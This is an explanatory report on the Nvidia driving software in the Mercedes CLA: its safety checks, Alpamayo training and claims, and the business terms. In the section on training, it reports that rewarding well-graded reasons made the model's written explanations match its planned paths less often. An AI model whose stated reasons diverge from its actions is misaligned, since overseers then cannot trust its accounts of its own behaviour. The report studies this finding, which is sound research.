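In an unprotected left turn, the driver has a green light but no green arrow, and has to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic before crossing its lane. The figures below are illustrative. The CLA is waiting to turn, and an oncoming car is 70 metres away, travelling at 14 metres per second (about 31 mph). A pedestrian has just started to cross the side street. The CLA needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane.

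The end-to-end model turns the images, radar data and route into a trajectory. Human drivers often take a gap of this size, so a model trained on their driving may propose going immediately. It never has to calculate the gap's length in seconds.

The classical program calculates that the oncoming car, at 14 metres per second, will arrive in five seconds, which leaves a margin of one second. If its rules require two seconds, the program rejects the turn. It also predicts that the pedestrian will still be in the side street in four seconds, so even with a longer gap the CLA would have to stop halfway through the turn, with its side exposed to oncoming traffic. The program's own trajectory keeps the car where it is.

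The selection module has the car wait. Five seconds later, the oncoming car has passed, the next one is 126 metres away, and the pedestrian has reached the far kerb. The gap is now nine seconds, which leaves a margin of five seconds. Both programs now produce a plan to turn, and the module can select the end-to-end model's plan because it is smoother.

The software keeps checking during the turn, when braking may no longer be the safe choice. If a cyclist appears from behind a parked van, a hard stop could leave the CLA across the oncoming lane. A simple rule to brake for obstacles is therefore not enough, and the software has to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of continuing.

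George and Quartz both rode in a CLA that completed an unprotected left turn. According to the summary of Tariq's drive, the classical program handles right of way and the stop line, and the learned program contributes timing and comfort. A passenger can't tell which program's trajectory the car is following, so a smooth turn is little evidence of how well the check works.

### How software can score candidate paths

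Nvidia does not appear to have published the formula that the CLA uses to choose a path. Its research gives one example of how such a choice can work, though this is not the code in the car. In 2024 the company won a contest for end-to-end driving models at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, CTech reported. *Hydra-MDP* (Li et al., 2024) describes the method.

Their system starts with a fixed set of several thousand trajectories taken from human driving. During training, a rule-based program that has the true position of every object scores each trajectory. The neural network learns to predict those scores from sensor data alone. It also learns to predict how closely each trajectory matches what the human driver did.

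The contest combined the scores roughly as follows:

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) ÷ 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it does. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and otherwise 0. P measures progress along the route from 0 to 1. T is 1 if the car keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. N and D multiply everything else, so a path that fails either one scores zero.

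Applied to the first moment of the left turn, with invented values, the formula gives these results:

| Path | N | D | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now, into the tight gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Creep forward and wait | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cut the corner over the kerb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting gets the highest score, but only narrowly. If the car stood completely still, P would be 0 and waiting would score 0.58, the same as turning into the tight gap. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a small change can make the car take a gap when it would otherwise have waited. The formula also can't correct predicted scores that are wrong. A network that misses the oncoming car will give the tight gap full marks.

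In *Hydra-MDP*, the rules shape the network's training. DRIVE AV also runs a rule-based program alongside the network while the car is moving, and this program may catch a bad prediction.

### What the second program can catch

A classical check works best when the relevant fact is clear and the classical program has detected it. If the program has located a pedestrian and the proposed trajectory passes through that spot, it can reject the trajectory. The same applies to a red light, a speed limit or a gap that is too short. The check works regardless of why the end-to-end model made the mistake.

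Waymo, the American robotaxi company, similarly argues against depending on a single model. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that relying on one end-to-end system is risky and that even the largest AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has an interest in making this argument because it competes with the companies it is criticising, but the point is sound, and Nvidia's design partly addresses it.

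A check can't apply a rule to something the software has misunderstood. Crossing attendants who moved around with hand-held stop signs seem to have confused at least a couple of the cars at the San Francisco demonstrations, according to *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist*. "Stop at a stop sign" is a good rule for a sign on a post, but with a hand-held sign the software has to work out whether the attendant is showing it to this car, showing it to someone else or just carrying it.

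The bigger weakness is that the two programs share sensors. To use invented numbers, suppose the end-to-end model mishandles one hazard in 10,000, and the classical program misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If their failures are unrelated, both programs fail on one hazard in ten million. Now suppose glare hides one hazard in 100,000 from the only camera that could show it. Both programs would fail on those hazards, a hundred times as many as they would miss through unrelated failures. When shared failures dominate like this, improving either program brings little benefit.

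Radar reduces the problem for large solid objects because glare doesn't affect it, but it doesn't help with traffic lights. The two programs probably also share the one Orin chip, so a fault that stopped the chip could stop both. Spyrosoft says in *NVIDIA Alpamayo and the AI case for L4 autonomy* that neither program is a "single point of failure". That may be true of the software, but it doesn't cover the cameras and the computer that both programs need.

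If the check rejects every trajectory with a slight risk, the car will hesitate at junctions and brake for harmless objects, and a driver behind may run into it. A looser check makes the car drive more naturally but lets more mistakes through. The public descriptions do not show how strict Nvidia has made the check.

When the programs disagree, what Huang calls a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them inside the car. As he describes it, the evaluator depends on measuring confidence, which is difficult because neural networks can give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the end-to-end model does this, its confidence level won't trigger a switch to the classical program, and the car has to rely on the classical program to find a specific fault in the trajectory. Nvidia has given no figures for how often the evaluator switches. The driver can overrule both programs.

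### What Halos adds

The classical program covers decisions on the road but doesn't protect against a faulty chip, a hacker or a careless software change. Halos is meant to cover these risks too, "from cloud to car" (Nvidia, 2026), and much of its value comes from this less visible work.

In an article about the CLA, Nvidia lists three outside or formal standards:

- ISO 21434 deals with cybersecurity. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's processes for developing automotive chips and software.
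- ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. Nvidia says DriveOS 6.0, its system software, meets the standard at level D, the strictest of its four safety levels.
- The United Nations body for vehicle rules, UNECE, sets safety requirements for complex electronic systems. TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company, assessed DRIVE AV against them, and Nvidia says it passed.

These checks are worthwhile, but none of them measures how often the car misjudges a gap in traffic, and a certified chip can run a badly trained model without any electronic fault. ISO 26262 is also poorly suited to neural networks. Spyrosoft points out that the standard's methods assume engineers can predict how a system will behave, and that they can't do this for a model with ten billion parameters.

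In October 2026, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE, an addition that addresses driving behaviour more directly. It connects simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and the monitoring of cars in use, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Developers define scenarios and pass marks for each stage, which gives them a record linking a safety claim to the tests behind it. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, describes the result as traceable safety evidence for regulators.

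In hardware tests, engineers connect the real car computer to simulated sensors and run a scenario at normal speed. These tests can reveal problems that ordinary simulation misses. For example, if the software picks the right moment to brake but the chip takes half a second too long to reach that decision, a slower simulation on a data-centre machine might never show the delay.

Matta's *Mercedes bringt Point-to-Point-Fahrassistenz nach Deutschland* lists Halos among the foundations of Assist Pro. That does not mean the CLA went through Halos SAFE, which Nvidia announced long after the demonstration drives. Published results for the CLA, including scenarios and pass rates, would be stronger evidence than the framework's name.

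### From a driver's correction to an update

Nvidia describes its development system as three computers. It uses data-centre machines called DGX for training, programs called Omniverse and Cosmos for simulation, and the AGX computer in the car for driving. Recordings from cars become material for the next round of training and testing.

According to heise online, the developers record critical situations, such as a driver taking over after a CLA passes a parked truck too closely, and people examine the camera images and other sensor data. Nvidia's software then simulates many variations of the incident, and the results are used to improve the driving software. The learning takes place in the data centre, and cars receive the improved software as an over-the-air update. Mercedes officials told George that updates might come every three months.

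Engineers cannot test a correction just by replaying the original recording. If the new software steers half a metre further left, the cameras should show the truck from a different angle, but the recording contains only the old view. Nvidia therefore uses neural reconstruction to turn the recording into a three-dimensional scene. According to the summary of Tariq's drive, engineers can then move the car's viewpoint, change when a pedestrian steps out or add another parked truck. At the media day in San Francisco, Kani showed reporters, including Gizmodo's, how one real event can produce many such scenarios.

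This lets engineers test how the software handles events that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, such as a child running out between two cars. Xinzhou Wu, who heads Nvidia's automotive business, told Quartz that the company runs a million simulated tests a day on 2,000 graphics processors, using 100,000 scenarios. That averages ten tests per scenario and just under three minutes of processor time per test.

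A million tests a day is weaker evidence than it sounds, because variations of the same junction have much in common and simulated pedestrians only do what the simulation allows. The tests also leave out any scenario that nobody has recorded or invented. Simulation is most convincing for checking that a new version still handles old problems, since fixing one fault in a neural network can make the network worse at something else.

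Kani gave Quartz an example of the loop. An earlier version of the software had been "really bad" on much the same San Francisco route. The team broke down the hardest situations and added real and synthetic data, and six weeks later the drive was much better. This is good evidence that Nvidia can fix known problems quickly, but weaker evidence of how the software handles streets the team hasn't worked on, where most owners will be driving.

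heise online noticed that, of two test cars with identical software and sensors, one changed lanes sometimes sooner and sometimes later than the other. Small differences in traffic can lead to different choices, so tests need to be repeated even when the software stays the same, because one successful run doesn't show that the next will go the same way.

The software has to be adapted for each new country. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that Mercedes and Nvidia adapted it to German junctions and signs. Some German traffic lights are switched off at night, and priority then depends on the signs. In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. A classical program with only the Californian rule would stop at a dark light on a German priority road, which the drivers behind would not expect.

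## Is it the first car with Nvidia's software, and does it run Alpamayo?

The CLA appears to be the first production car with Nvidia's own driving software, though earlier cars had Nvidia's driving chips. It almost certainly does not run Nvidia's published Alpamayo model, which is too slow for the car's computer. Neither company appears to have said whether the car runs a smaller related model.

### What Nvidia claimed in January 2026

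Axios reported that Huang called the CLA Nvidia's "first entire stack endeavor" at CES. In its own account of the speech, Nvidia (2026) goes further, writing that Huang announced the "first passenger car featuring Alpamayo" and named the CLA as that car. "Featuring" could mean that Alpamayo runs in the car, or only that Nvidia used it during development.

Nvidia was more careful when it wrote about the car itself. In its announcement of the CLA's driver assistance, Nvidia credits DRIVE AV and does not mention Alpamayo. In an article about the car's Euro NCAP result, Nvidia says that Alpamayo models gain an extra layer of protection when they run alongside DRIVE AV's classical safety stack, but it doesn't say that the CLA combines the two.

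### First in what sense?

The CLA was not the first car with an Nvidia driving chip. Nvidia's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the Volvo EX90, an electric SUV that Volvo began delivering in 2024, as using DRIVE AGX Orin. Toyota also plans to use Orin, with Nvidia's DriveOS. Neither case contradicts Huang, who claimed that Mercedes had taken Nvidia's driving software as well as its chip.

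The CLA was probably the first car to use that software in any function, but it did so before the CES speech. In June 2025, Nvidia announced that DRIVE AV was "now in full production" and that carmakers could adopt some of its functions without the rest, such as parking, automated lane changes or active safety. Nvidia named no car that used the software, and may have meant by "production" only that it was ready for carmakers to install.

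The Euro NCAP result is better evidence. The CLA achieved the highest overall score of the 49 models it tested in 2025, and Nvidia says DRIVE AV contributed to that score. Nvidia names automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance as the kinds of technology that count towards such a score. Only standard equipment counts towards the award, so CLAs already on European roads probably use DRIVE AV for at least some of these functions.

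Neither company appears to have published a list of which functions run on whose software. Nvidia also credits the score to "MB.DRIVE active safety features", Mercedes's name for them. The lane centring in basic Assist may also run on DRIVE AV, but this is unconfirmed. Emergency braking is a small part of what Huang was promoting, so an owner could have had Nvidia's software since 2025 without the car ever making a turn by itself.

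Mercedes has not put Nvidia's point-to-point city driving on general sale in the US, so the CLA's place as the first car there to offer it is still only planned. Nvidia wrote that it would bring the function to US roads "starting with Mercedes-Benz", and no other carmaker appears to have sold Nvidia's version earlier. The claim to be first also leaves out other companies' city driving software, such as Momenta's in Chinese CLAs and Tesla's own.

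### What Alpamayo 1 does

Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and text, and produces text and a planned movement. Nvidia released it as Alpamayo-R1 on 3 December 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). Nvidia renamed it Alpamayo 1 at CES.

The model has ten billion parameters. About eight billion are in Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia trained on questions about physical scenes. The other two billion are in an "action expert", which produces the path. These figures come from Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page that the company wrote in August 2026 for AI systems that answer questions about Alpamayo. By default, the model uses the last four images from each of four cameras, along with the car's recent motion.

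The model uses these inputs to generate a written reason for the car's next manoeuvre and a path for the next 6.4 seconds, with a point every tenth of a second. In one roadworks scene, its output described the car as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

Nvidia wants the written reasons to help with rare events. A model that only imitates human drivers has few examples to learn from when almost none of its recordings show an event, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. A model that has also learned to connect causes with decisions may cope better with a combination of events it hasn't seen before. Engineers can also read the reasons after the model makes a mistake.

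The action expert doesn't place the 64 points directly. For each tenth of a second it predicts an acceleration, *a*, and a curvature, *κ*, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. Simple equations then update the car's speed, *v*, and its heading, *θ*:

new *v* = *v* + 0.1*a*

new *θ* = *θ* + 0.1*κv* + 0.005*κa*

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared on a curve with a radius of 50 metres slows to 9.8 metres per second and turns by about 1.1 degrees in a tenth of a second. Each point on the path is calculated from the one before, so the path can't include a sideways jump that no car could make.

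### The three training stages

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, describe how Nvidia turned Cosmos-Reason into a driving model.

1. **Learning to output movements.** The researchers converted each recorded path into 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 points. The model learned to predict these tokens in the same way a language model predicts words. The action expert separately learned to start from random numbers and turn them into a smooth path in a few steps. The finished model uses the action expert because it is faster: it needs about 9 milliseconds for a path, compared with 222 milliseconds for producing the tokens one at a time.

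2. **Learning to give reasons.** The model then studied 700,000 video segments, each with a short explanation of the driver's decision. Human annotators first listed possible causes using only the two seconds before the decision, and then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. Without this separation, an annotator might explain the braking by a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and large AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

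3. **Learning from scores.** In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced several answers for each scene and received a score for each. A larger reasoning model graded the written reason from 0 to 5. A simple program checked whether the reason matched the planned path. A third score penalised collisions, jerky movements and paths far from the human driver's.

The third stage shows that a model can learn to give better reasons while acting on them less often. When the researchers rewarded only good reasons, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of reasons that matched the path fell from 62% to 53%. When they also rewarded matching, the share rose to 85%. Adding the safety score lowered it slightly, to 83%, but almost halved the rate of close encounters with other road users, from 6.9% to 3.7%.

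Even after all three stages, the reason and the path disagreed in about one case in six. An engineer who reads "slowing for the cyclist" can't be sure the car was about to slow down, let alone that the cyclist was the cause.

These results come from a test model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Nvidia published Alpamayo 1 without the third stage, reinforcement learning, and added it in the next version, Alpamayo 1.5, in March 2026.

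### What the paper found

The current abstract reports up to 12% more accurate planning on difficult scenes, 35% fewer close encounters in simulation, and a latency of 99 milliseconds in road tests.

The 12% comes from comparing planned paths with the path a human driver took over the following six seconds. On difficult scenes, the average error was 99 centimetres for a model without written reasons and 87 centimetres for one with them. On more ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%. The models had 0.5 billion parameters and planned six paths for each scene. Only the path closest to the human driver's counted, whereas a car on the road has to choose one path without knowing which will be best.

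The researchers chose 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each for the simulation. The first version of the paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports that cases where the car left the drivable area fell by 35%, from 17% of scenes to 11%, and that close encounters fell by 25%, from 4% to 3%. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues revised the abstract, which now gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also applies the 17% and 11% figures to close encounters. The revision may have corrected a mislabelled result, but the new abstract doesn't explain the change.

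The fall from 17% to 11% is a small number of incidents, about eight instead of 13 across 75 scenes. The other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulation repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so other vehicles would not brake to let it in. When the researchers counted only departures from the road and close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same for both models, at 0.87 kilometres with reasons and 0.86 without.

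Nvidia has since run a larger test with 913 simulated scenes. It reports scores of 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 and 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, where higher is better. This is stronger evidence that the models are improving, but Alpamayo 1.5 has both a newer vision-language model and the extra training stage, so the scores don't show which change helped.

The researchers report that a test vehicle drove through complex city traffic without human intervention, but they don't name the vehicle or give the distance. According to the abstract, the road tests "confirm" a response time of 99 milliseconds, but the paper's breakdown of that time comes from an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card.

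Generating a 40-token reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. A language model normally has to read all its parameters from memory for each token. The language part of the published model has eight billion parameters, so at two bytes each it would have to read 16 gigabytes in 1.75 milliseconds, about five times faster than the card's memory allows. The 99-millisecond figure therefore probably comes from a much smaller version.

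### Why the CLA does not run the published model

On its August reference page, Nvidia describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". A teacher model runs in a data centre, and a "student" model small and fast enough for a car learns from its answers, a process called distillation. Nvidia names the newer DRIVE AGX Thor as the computer for these students, but the CLA has Orin.

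The same page lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as a common mistake. Nvidia also names the organisations it connects with Alpamayo, including Lucid, JLR and Uber. It lists Mercedes only as a partner for its wider DRIVE products and warns readers not to confuse the two groups. This is the most direct evidence available, and it is more credible because it corrects an impression that Nvidia's keynote report helped to create.

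| | Alpamayo 1 as published | CLA with Assist Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | Not disclosed |
| Sensors | Four cameras by default | Ten cameras, five radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors |
| Writes out reasons | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Hardware | Graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory | Orin, up to 254 TOPS |
| Nvidia's stated purpose | Research, and training smaller models | Supervised driving |

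The hardware requirements support the same conclusion. At two bytes each, the model's ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes of memory before the computer stores any camera images. This is why Nvidia asks for a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes. A copy of the model published by z-lab lists 11 billion parameters in the same two-byte format, which would take 22 gigabytes.

Memory size alone can't establish whether the CLA runs Alpamayo. Neither company appears to have published how much memory the car's driving computer has, and engineers can compress each parameter to one byte or half a byte, which would reduce the 20 gigabytes to ten or five.

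Speed is the harder limit. Orin can read at most 200 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the 16 gigabytes of the language part would take 80 milliseconds for every token. Generating a 40-token reason would take 3.2 seconds, and a car at 25 miles per hour would cover about 35 metres before it had a new path. Compressing the language part to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to 0.8 seconds, still eight times the 100 milliseconds that Nvidia's researchers regard as typical for real-time driving. Faster ways of generating text could help, but a smaller model is the obvious solution.

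The current flagship, Alpamayo 2 Super, is even less suitable for a car. It has 34 billion parameters and used about 76 gigabytes of memory in Nvidia's test with seven cameras, more than the 64 gigabytes available even on Thor.

The licence is weaker evidence that the CLA doesn't run Alpamayo. Nvidia released Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use only, but it owns the model, could license it to Mercedes separately, and has since permitted commercial use.

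### How the two products became one in the press

Several reports in January said Alpamayo would be in the CLA. Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026) reported that the car would have Nvidia's entire driving stack, "including the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities". TechSpot (2026) wrote that the Alpamayo platform would "debut" in the CLA, and ArenaEV wrote that CLA drivers would be the first to experience the new "brain".

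The journalists had good reason to think the CLA runs Alpamayo. Huang introduced Alpamayo, spoke about a car that reasons about what it is going to do, and then showed a video of a drive through San Francisco. Nvidia's own report of the speech also linked Alpamayo to the car.

Nvidia's written material from the same week made the distinction clearer. According to the press release, which IT-Online reprinted, developers can adapt Alpamayo 1 into "smaller runtime models" for vehicles. Just Auto's *Nvidia to launch its AI based autonomous technology in 2026* correctly named DRIVE AV as the CLA's software. But the keynote was the more exciting story, and a reader who saw only coverage of it would reasonably have expected a Mercedes that could explain its driving.

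Nvidia later made the names harder to separate. In July 2026 it still presented DRIVE AV as the driving software and Alpamayo as a set of open models and tools. In August, its list of common mistakes included the statement "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack". By November, the company had put the Alpamayo name on the web page where it used to present DRIVE AV. There, Nvidia divides Alpamayo into two parts:

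- The Alpamayo Open Platform contains the open models, simulation programs and datasets.
- The Alpamayo Stack is the complete driving software for cars, including the Halos safety technology.

So Nvidia's own branding was now close to the statement it had called a mistake three months earlier, in August. A salesperson who says that the CLA runs the "Alpamayo Stack" may be using the new name for DRIVE AV. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the car runs the published model or writes out reasons for its decisions, but the new name isn't evidence of either.

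### What Nvidia has not disclosed

The CLA's end-to-end model may still be connected to Alpamayo. It could have been trained to imitate an Alpamayo model. Nvidia could also have used Alpamayo to label training videos or to grade the CLA's driving in simulation, without running any part of it in the car. Nvidia's reference page lists all these uses, but the company doesn't say whether it applied any of them to the CLA.

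Wang and colleagues built their reasoning model on an earlier one, Alpamayo-VA, which turns images into movements without writing out reasons. If the CLA's model is related to Alpamayo-VA, Huang's claim could be true in a narrow sense, even though the car lacks the reasoning that made Alpamayo news. The credits of the research paper name Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software, as head of development "on the production side". The research and production teams clearly worked together, but that doesn't show which model is in the car.

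Nvidia expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, which is also when Mercedes plans to bring Assist Pro to American drivers, so the CLA could be one of those cars. But Nvidia would need to have made a distilled model for the CLA's Orin chip, and it has announced them only for Thor. If the distilled models do need Thor, a software update won't bring them to the CLAs that Mercedes has already sold.

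## Who built what, and how is the money shared?

Nvidia supplies the chip and most of the driving software in CLAs sold in the West. Mercedes sells the driving assistance, and Nvidia is due a share of the revenue. Neither company appears to have disclosed the split.

### The 2020 agreement

On 23 June 2020, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia announced plans to develop an in-car computing system together and introduce it across Mercedes's next generation of cars from 2024. Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, had paused an alliance with BMW on automated driving the week before, Lee reported for Reuters, so Mercedes had reason to look for a partner.

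The full announcement appears in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA to Build Software-Defined Computing Architecture for Automated Driving* (2020). Nvidia would provide the Orin chip and its system software. Mercedes would fit the computer as standard and sell new functions over the air during the car's life. The companies would develop the driving applications together, covering Levels 2 and 3 and automated parking up to Level 4. A main feature would be driving regular routes "from address to address", which is close to what Assist Pro does now.

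From the first day, one text described joint development, but Nvidia's account gave the company a bigger role. In *Mercedes-Benz, NVIDIA Partner to Build the World’s Most Advanced, Software-Defined Vehicles*, Danny Shapiro, then Nvidia's senior director of automotive, wrote that Nvidia's complete driving software, including perception, mapping and planning, would run in the entire Mercedes line-up.

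The plan has come only partly true. Mercedes presented the CLA in 2025, a year after the intended start, and the joint system it is preparing to sell in the West is Level 2, not Level 3. The equipment also isn't standard on every new model; the electric GLC is an exception.

### How the revenue share works

Shapiro declined to give Reuters the financial terms in 2020. In February 2023, Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, said that Mercedes would share revenue with Nvidia and in return pay less for the chips upfront, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2023). "You only pay for a heavily subsidized chip," he said, and the partners then work out how to earn as much as possible together.

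This let Mercedes put a powerful computer in a car without knowing whether the buyer would pay to use it. Källenius argued that little money would be lost if drivers left some functions off. Mercedes earned more than €1 billion from software-related sales in 2022 and hoped to earn a high single-digit number of billions of euros by 2030.

Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's head of automotive, described the rest of the terms in 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?* (2026). According to Wu, Nvidia charges Mercedes no development fee, and the companies start sharing the money when customers buy the driver-assistance package. The article is a machine translation from Chinese and in places confuses Wu with Shapiro, so its exact wording is unreliable. But Wu's description fits what Källenius said three years earlier.

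Neither Wu nor Källenius gave a percentage, so the table below applies invented percentages to the announced price of $3,950 for three years of Assist Pro. It ignores tax, discounts and any dealer commission.

| Nvidia's assumed share | Nvidia's revenue per package sold | Average per CLA if 20% of buyers take it | Average per CLA if 50% take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $395 | $79 | $198 |
| 30% | $1,185 | $237 | $593 |
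| 50% | $1,975 | $395 | $988 |

If Nvidia gets 30%, Mercedes would keep $2,765 of each package. Nvidia's amount also depends on which sales count. If the partners share only the $2,000 that Assist Pro costs on top of basic Assist, Nvidia's share would fall to $600.

These terms put much of the risk on Nvidia. It pays engineers for years before the first sale, and if Mercedes delays the launch or few drivers want the package, Nvidia waits longer or earns less. Wu told 42HOW that nearly 4,000 people at Nvidia work on autonomous driving. If each cost $300,000 a year, another invented figure, the bill would be $1.2 billion. To cover it, Nvidia would need to sell about a million packages a year at $1,185 each, equal to more than 40% of the 2.39 million cars Mercedes sold worldwide in 2019. Those 4,000 people also work for Nvidia's other customers, but with costs on this scale, Nvidia can't develop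 the software for Mercedes alone.

42HOW says that when carmakers sell driver assistance as an option, few people buy it, so the carmakers raise the price to recover their costs, and even fewer people buy it. Chinese carmakers more often include the hardware in the price of the car. Wu said in the same interview that Nvidia's business model would start to change and that systems like Assist Pro would no longer involve profit-sharing, which would make them cheaper for users. It is unclear whether this applies to the existing Mercedes contract. If Nvidia charged a fixed fee for each car instead, Mercedes would carry more of the risk that drivers don't subscribe.

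### Who is responsible for each layer

In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Wu says Nvidia works with Mercedes "like a tier one, or tier 1.5". A tier-one supplier delivers a finished system, such as the brakes, directly to the carmaker. Engineers from both companies fit Nvidia's software to the car.

The companies don't appear to have published a full division of the work, so some of the entries below are inferences.

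| Layer | Company | Documented or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (Orin) | Nvidia | Documented | The 2020 announcement |
| System software on the driving computer (DriveOS) | Nvidia | Documented | Nvidia's account of the CLA's safety certificates |
| MB.OS | Mercedes | Documented | Mercedes-Benz says it defines and controls the architecture |
| Driving model | Nvidia, with work by Mercedes | Documented, but not the size of Mercedes's part | NVIDIA credits its DRIVE AV software |
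| Classical safety stack | Nvidia | Documented | Wu, in The Verge |
| Sensor selection | Mercedes, with advice from Nvidia | Inferred | The CLA differs from Nvidia's reference design |
| Steering feel | Mercedes decides; both companies tune it | Inferred | Wu says the software must suit Mercedes's "design DNA" |
| Driver monitoring | Mercedes | Inferred | Earlier Mercedes models already detected inactive drivers |
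| Validation | Both | Documented | Shapiro's 2020 account |
| Approval | Mercedes | Partly documented | Mercedes deals with the German and Chinese authorities |
| Customer support | Mercedes | Inferred | Owners buy the function with a Mercedes account |

The sensor entry is inferred from a comparison between the CLA and Nvidia's Hyperion reference design, which Nvidia says the car uses. Wu describes the cheaper version of the current design, Hyperion 10, as having ten cameras and three radars, two radars fewer than the CLA. Mercedes is the most likely to have made the final decision to add the extra two or keep them from an earlier plan, because it pays for the parts and has to find room for them.

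Nvidia and Mercedes probably split validation in a similar way. Nvidia runs the simulations. Wu told The Verge that the company was "looking at running five million tests" a day, five times the figure Wu gave Quartz. Mercedes has the prototypes and test drivers, and it knows how a particular model's brakes and steering respond.

Mercedes-Benz's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the carmaker is working closely with the federal transport ministry to prepare the German launch. Mercedes also obtained permission to test Level 4 cars in Beijing. Nvidia contributes evidence for approval, such as TÜV Rheinland's assessment of DRIVE AV, but the authorities approve the whole car, not just its software.

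Owners are most likely to notice that two companies built the system when they need support. Suppose a CLA keeps braking for the shadow of a bridge. The owner would complain to Mercedes, but a workshop can't retrain a neural network, so Mercedes would have to pass the problem to engineers who can. Most of them presumably work for Nvidia. The owner would then wait for the next update. According to Wu, Nvidia and its carmaker customers negotiate in advance which of them is liable for what.

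### Where the two accounts conflict

Huang said at CES in January 2026 that the CLA had taken several thousand people and at least five years, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Mercedes calls itself the "architect" and counts Nvidia as one of several partners.

Accounts of who wrote the software differ mostly in emphasis. Huang also said that "we built the entire stack together", and Wu calls the software co-developed. In 2023 Nvidia described it as "jointly developed" with Mercedes. Nvidia's "full stack" therefore shouldn't be read as a claim that Mercedes wrote none of the code. Similarly, a company can be in charge of the software without writing all of it. These descriptions don't show how much each company contributed.

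Huang's headcount of "several thousand" also needs care, because it is close to the size of Nvidia's whole autonomous-driving workforce, and many of those people build chips, simulation tools or open models that Nvidia offers to every carmaker. The five years roughly match the time since the 2020 agreement, but Reuters reported in 2020 that the companies had already worked together on AI and autonomous driving for more than five years.

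The companies' accounts conflict more over control. Huang said Nvidia would deploy, operate and maintain the software "for as long as we shall live". Mercedes says it defines and controls the architecture, and it presents updates as a function of MB.OS. Both companies can maintain parts of the system, but one of them must have the final say on whether a new version goes out to owners. Mercedes probably does, because it sells the car and answers to the regulator for it. Neither company appears to have confirmed this.

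In 2020, Shapiro wrote that Nvidia's driving software would run in every next-generation Mercedes, from entry level to high end. Mercedes now has two other suppliers of the same kind of software, so the plan to use Nvidia's in every car no longer holds.

### Momenta and Wayve

Mercedes says it chose Momenta for the Chinese CLA because of Momenta's expertise in the region. This is plausible, since Chinese roads, rules and driving habits differ from Western ones, and restrictions on moving data across borders make it harder to train one model for all markets.

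KrASIA's *From dominance to doubt*, a translated investigation by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, gives a less flattering reason. In mid-2023, Källenius and a senior colleague reportedly drove between American cities to compare Nvidia's system with Momenta's, and Momenta's drove better, although its engineers had spent less than a month adapting it to US roads. In February 2024, Wu took a group of Nvidia managers to Shanghai to work intensively on development for six weeks. In a later test for Mercedes in Shanghai, Momenta's car needed almost no help from the driver, while Nvidia's braked abruptly and accelerated unpredictably. Mercedes then moved the contracts for several China-specific models to Momenta.

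36Kr relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have worked for Nvidia's competitors. But its central claim is consistent with what Mercedes did in public, and Wu has acknowledged that the early stages of the Mercedes project "were not very smooth". The comparison is more than two years old, and Nvidia has since rebuilt much of its software, so the results can't show which company's current version drives better.

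36Kr reports that an American Nvidia employee struck the table in a meeting and told Mercedes staff that the two companies were equals, not "client-vendor". Whether or not it happened that way, the revenue share does make the relationship unusual, because Mercedes buys Nvidia's chips but Nvidia also has its own money in the product.

The newest supplier is Wayve, the British company whose demonstration car Dickmann compared with the CLA. On 22 September 2026, Mercedes signed a production agreement to put Wayve's AI Driver into future cars within two years, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026). The system will do the same job as Assist Pro, assisting along a whole route in cities and on highways. Popa (2026) stresses in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that this is driving assistance, not autonomy. Mercedes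 says Wayve's software will go into "a new Mercedes-Benz model" but hasn't named it.

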